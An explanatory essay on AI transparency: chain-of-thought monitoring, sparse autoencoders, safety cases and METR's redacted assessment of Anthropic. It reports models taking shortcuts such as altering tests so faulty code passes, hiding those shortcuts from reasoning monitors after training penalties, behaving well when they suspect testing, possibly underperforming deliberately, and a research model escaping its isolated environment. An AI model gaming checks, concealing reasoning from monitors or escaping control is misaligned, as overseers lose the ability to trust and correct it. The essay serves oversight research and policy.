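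Human ratings matter because even a fairly good judge can be wrong about most of the explanations it flags. Suppose 5% of 10,000 explanations contain a false claim, and the judge flags 80% of these but also 10% of the sound ones. It flags 400 faulty explanations and 950 sound ones, so about 70% of its flags are wrong. The team can't work this out from the scores alone, so it needs people to check a sample of both flagged and unflagged explanations.

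Hossain and colleagues built a tool that shows the evidence behind three automated scores for explanations of answers about images. One of the scores measures how strongly an explanation supports the model's answer over the alternatives. In one example, the model wrongly said that a cow and a sheep had a symbiotic relationship, when the right answer was a competitive one. A second model put the explanation's support for "symbiotic" at 0.915 and for "competitive" at 0.995. The score was therefore

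$$\frac{0.915}{0.915 + 0.995} \approx 0.48$$

This correctly suggests that the explanation is weak. But the same explanation scored a perfect 1 for mentioning the relevant things in the picture, because it mentioned the cow and the sheep. An explanation can also give strong support to a wrong answer. One scored 1 for supporting a wrong answer about the concentration of two solutions.

Sixteen people, 13 of them students, then used the tool and a plainer, spreadsheet-like display of the same information to look for problems. In ten minutes they reported an average of 2.4 problems using the tool and 1.7 using the spreadsheet. The true difference could be close to zero, and nobody checked whether the reported problems were real.

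A more basic limit is that none of the three scores measures faithfulness. The model in this study wrote its explanation after choosing an answer, so even an accurate and well-argued explanation might have had nothing to do with how the model chose.

### Written reasoning

Many current language models produce written reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Because this reasoning comes first, it can influence the answer, so it may be better evidence of how the model reached it than an explanation written afterwards. Developers use the reasoning to look for shortcuts, which are ways to get a good score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that faulty code passes.

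*CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes an experiment in which one language model read the reasoning of another, a coding model, to look for shortcuts. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than monitoring only the coding model's actions and outputs. The monitor could also be weaker than the model it monitored.

Developers can also penalise a model during training whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. In the 2025 experiments, a little of this training improved both the models' capabilities and their behaviour. With too much of it, the models still took shortcuts, but their reasoning no longer mentioned them.

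Google later got a similar result by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety documentation. It was a small run that didn't contribute to any released model. Over the course of training:

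- words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning
- signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent
- the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who only counted the words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it had actually grown. If the 26% rise applies to the number of shortcuts, the figures combine like this:

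| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

On this reading, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The 61% fall therefore probably overstates how many shortcuts the model stopped mentioning. It measures vocabulary, and the model may still have mentioned many shortcuts in fewer or milder words.

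This was one small run, and Google inferred shortcuts from features of the solutions. But in a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at about the same rate throughout, so the penalty is the likely cause. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

#### Better behaviour or more visible faults

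Developers therefore have to choose between training that may improve behaviour and reasoning that stays informative. The 2025 paper calls the cost of leaving the reasoning alone a "monitorability tax". Whether it is worth paying depends on whether anyone will read the reasoning. With invented figures:

| | Reasoning penalised | Reasoning left alone |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with a shortcut | 5% | 8% |
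| Share of shortcuts not mentioned | 50% | 10% |
| Tasks with a shortcut if a monitor stops every mentioned one | 2.5% | 0.8% |

The model that takes more shortcuts is the safer choice if a monitor is used, and the worse choice otherwise. A laboratory that monitors its own models might reasonably leave the reasoning alone, but the bank would bear part of the risk if it used the model without a monitor or couldn't see the reasoning.

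Unpolished reasoning may also contain offensive or confused text that a company doesn't want customers to read. The company can hide the reasoning and show a cleaned-up summary, so it doesn't need to train the reasoning to look good. This keeps the reasoning useful to the company's testers but reduces transparency for everyone else.

A model's written reasoning can be incomplete even when developers leave it alone. In Google's run, the model's reasoning omitted about one shortcut in nine even at the start. A bank that sent refused applicants this kind of reasoning to explain a decision would need separate evidence that it was faithful to how the model reached that decision.

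Models also differ in how much they can control what they write in their reasoning, and the more control a model has, the less a tester can infer from its reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark that measures such control didn't exist yet. A system card can therefore be thorough when it is published and still omit a property that later turns out to matter.

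### Looking inside the model before release

Developers who have access to a model's internal calculations don't have to rely on what it writes. At each word, a language model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers. A person can't read such a list, but a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network trained for the purpose, tries to break it into recognisable parts:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i a_i d_i$$

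Here $x$ is the list of numbers, $b$ is a constant, and each $d_i$ is a fixed pattern from a large dictionary that the autoencoder learned. The weights $a_i$ show how strongly each pattern is present, and training pushes most of them to zero. Developers hope that the few remaining patterns, called features, correspond to concepts such as "French text" or "this looks like a test".

Anthropic used features like these in its pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the September 2025 system card. The model often wrote that it suspected it was being tested, so it may have behaved well only for that reason. The researchers looked for features that had grown stronger during training and found several related to fake or suspicious content. When they suppressed such features, the model misbehaved more often in some tests. Its awareness of being tested therefore probably accounted for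 some of its good behaviour.

This result is useful, and the ordinary tests couldn't have produced it. But the evidence is indirect, because suppressing a signal can disturb a model in other ways, and a feature's name is a researcher's interpretation of the texts that activate it.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders in March 2025. The researchers wanted to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. They compared detectors built from autoencoder features with a linear probe, a simple weighted sum of the model's internal numbers. The probe did better on the unfamiliar requests, although it is a far older method and needs less computation. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

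The two laboratories used sparse autoencoders for different purposes. Google DeepMind already knew what it wanted to detect and had labelled examples, conditions in which a probe should do well. Anthropic was partly searching for things it hadn't labelled in advance. As with SHAP, testing a suspicion is easier than forming one, and a developer with a clear suspicion may not need sparse autoencoders. They would be most valuable for finding problems nobody suspects, but one system card can't show how many such problems they miss.

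#### Did a release depend on it?

The Sonnet 4.5 card treats the internal signals as evidence about the model's behaviour but does not make any particular result a condition of release. Other documents use similarly loose wording. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 that its choice of safety standard for each model was "informed by the testing described here." That testing covered dangerous capabilities and misuse, and included a detailed assessment of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend).

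OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a risk threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence." According to its framework, some tests can help show that a model is still below a threshold, but passing them doesn't prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule out that they had. Readers can't tell from a holistic judgment whether any one piece of evidence affected the decision.

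Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) shows how much evidence there can be to weigh. Its alignment section begins on page 90, after long sections on misuse and loss of control. The report also examines whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately underperformed, which is close to the question Anthropic studied with internal signals.

A laboratory could make the role of interpretability much clearer by stating before the tests which finding about the model's internals would delay a release. Readers could then check whether the tests produced that finding and, if so, whether the laboratory delayed the release.

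### Safety cases as records of reasons

A system card mostly records results, while a safety case also requires the developer to argue from the results to a conclusion. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, describes safety cases as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large training run that uses trial and error. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

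OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, sets out the decisions that such arguments would have to support. The company had tightened its rules after a research model broke out of its isolated environment in July and entered another company's systems. A detailed summary appears in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A model now has to pass a safety review, which covers both the model and its safeguards, before it moves to the next stage:

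| Stage | Who uses the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff, for real work | Alignment, automatic filters and monitoring |
| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, automatic filters and later investigation |

If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training the model or withhold it. OpenAI also tests how easy a model is to monitor, during training and before release. A model that writes down its intention to cheat counts as easier to monitor than one that doesn't.

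Google's accident shows why a safety case needs to record its assumptions. Suppose a team argues at the start of training that a monitor reading the model's reasoning will catch most shortcuts. If the monitor catches every shortcut the reasoning mentions and no others, it misses 112 out of 1,000 at first. By the end of a run like Google's, the same monitor would miss 364 out of 1,000, and the team's argument would have failed.

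OpenAI's framework partly addresses this. When the company accepts a risk, it records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold." The bank's loan team needed a similar note on the gains and losses behind its refusal limit.

However, the company that wants to release the model also writes the argument for releasing it. An internal advisory group may review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This is better than leaving the decision to the product team, but the oversight is still internal. A safety case can also become a box-ticking exercise, as practitioners fear responsible-AI documentation in general has, particularly if the team chooses its conclusion before collecting the evidence. In the framework, the company promises to include details of the risk assessments in system cards or other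 reports, but it doesn't promise to publish the full justification.

Outsiders are beginning to get more access. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability specialist Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The protocols cover conflicts of interest, disputes and the timing of publication. Such assessors could check whether the evidence in a safety case supports its conclusion. Giving them access does not settle how much of their evidence the public will see, as METR's work at Anthropic shows.

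### What Anthropic redacted

In 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with access to extensive private data. Most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The public can read that conclusion but not most of the evidence for it.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential details that might help competing developers move faster. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also included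 a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a description of how a laboratory doubled its pace would help competitors, and people who worry about rapid AI progress might not want it published either. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so an outsider can't tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to reveal rather than just useful to rivals. Cofone and Strandburg's concern that companies exaggerate the harm from disclosure also applies, although METR at least saw what was removed.

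The missing evidence matters more than usual because much of it had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to put it together. If the evidence had clearly supported one conclusion, readers would have lost little by relying on METR's summary. Other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the same data, but they don't have access to it.

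METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private risk reports. In the public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

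The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but a reader could equally have taken it to mean 1.3. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

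California's law lets developers redact the documents it requires, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An official who doubts a redaction could therefore compare the two versions, as METR did. The rule would not have exposed the vague wording in Anthropic's report, though, because a report can give readers the wrong impression without any redactions.
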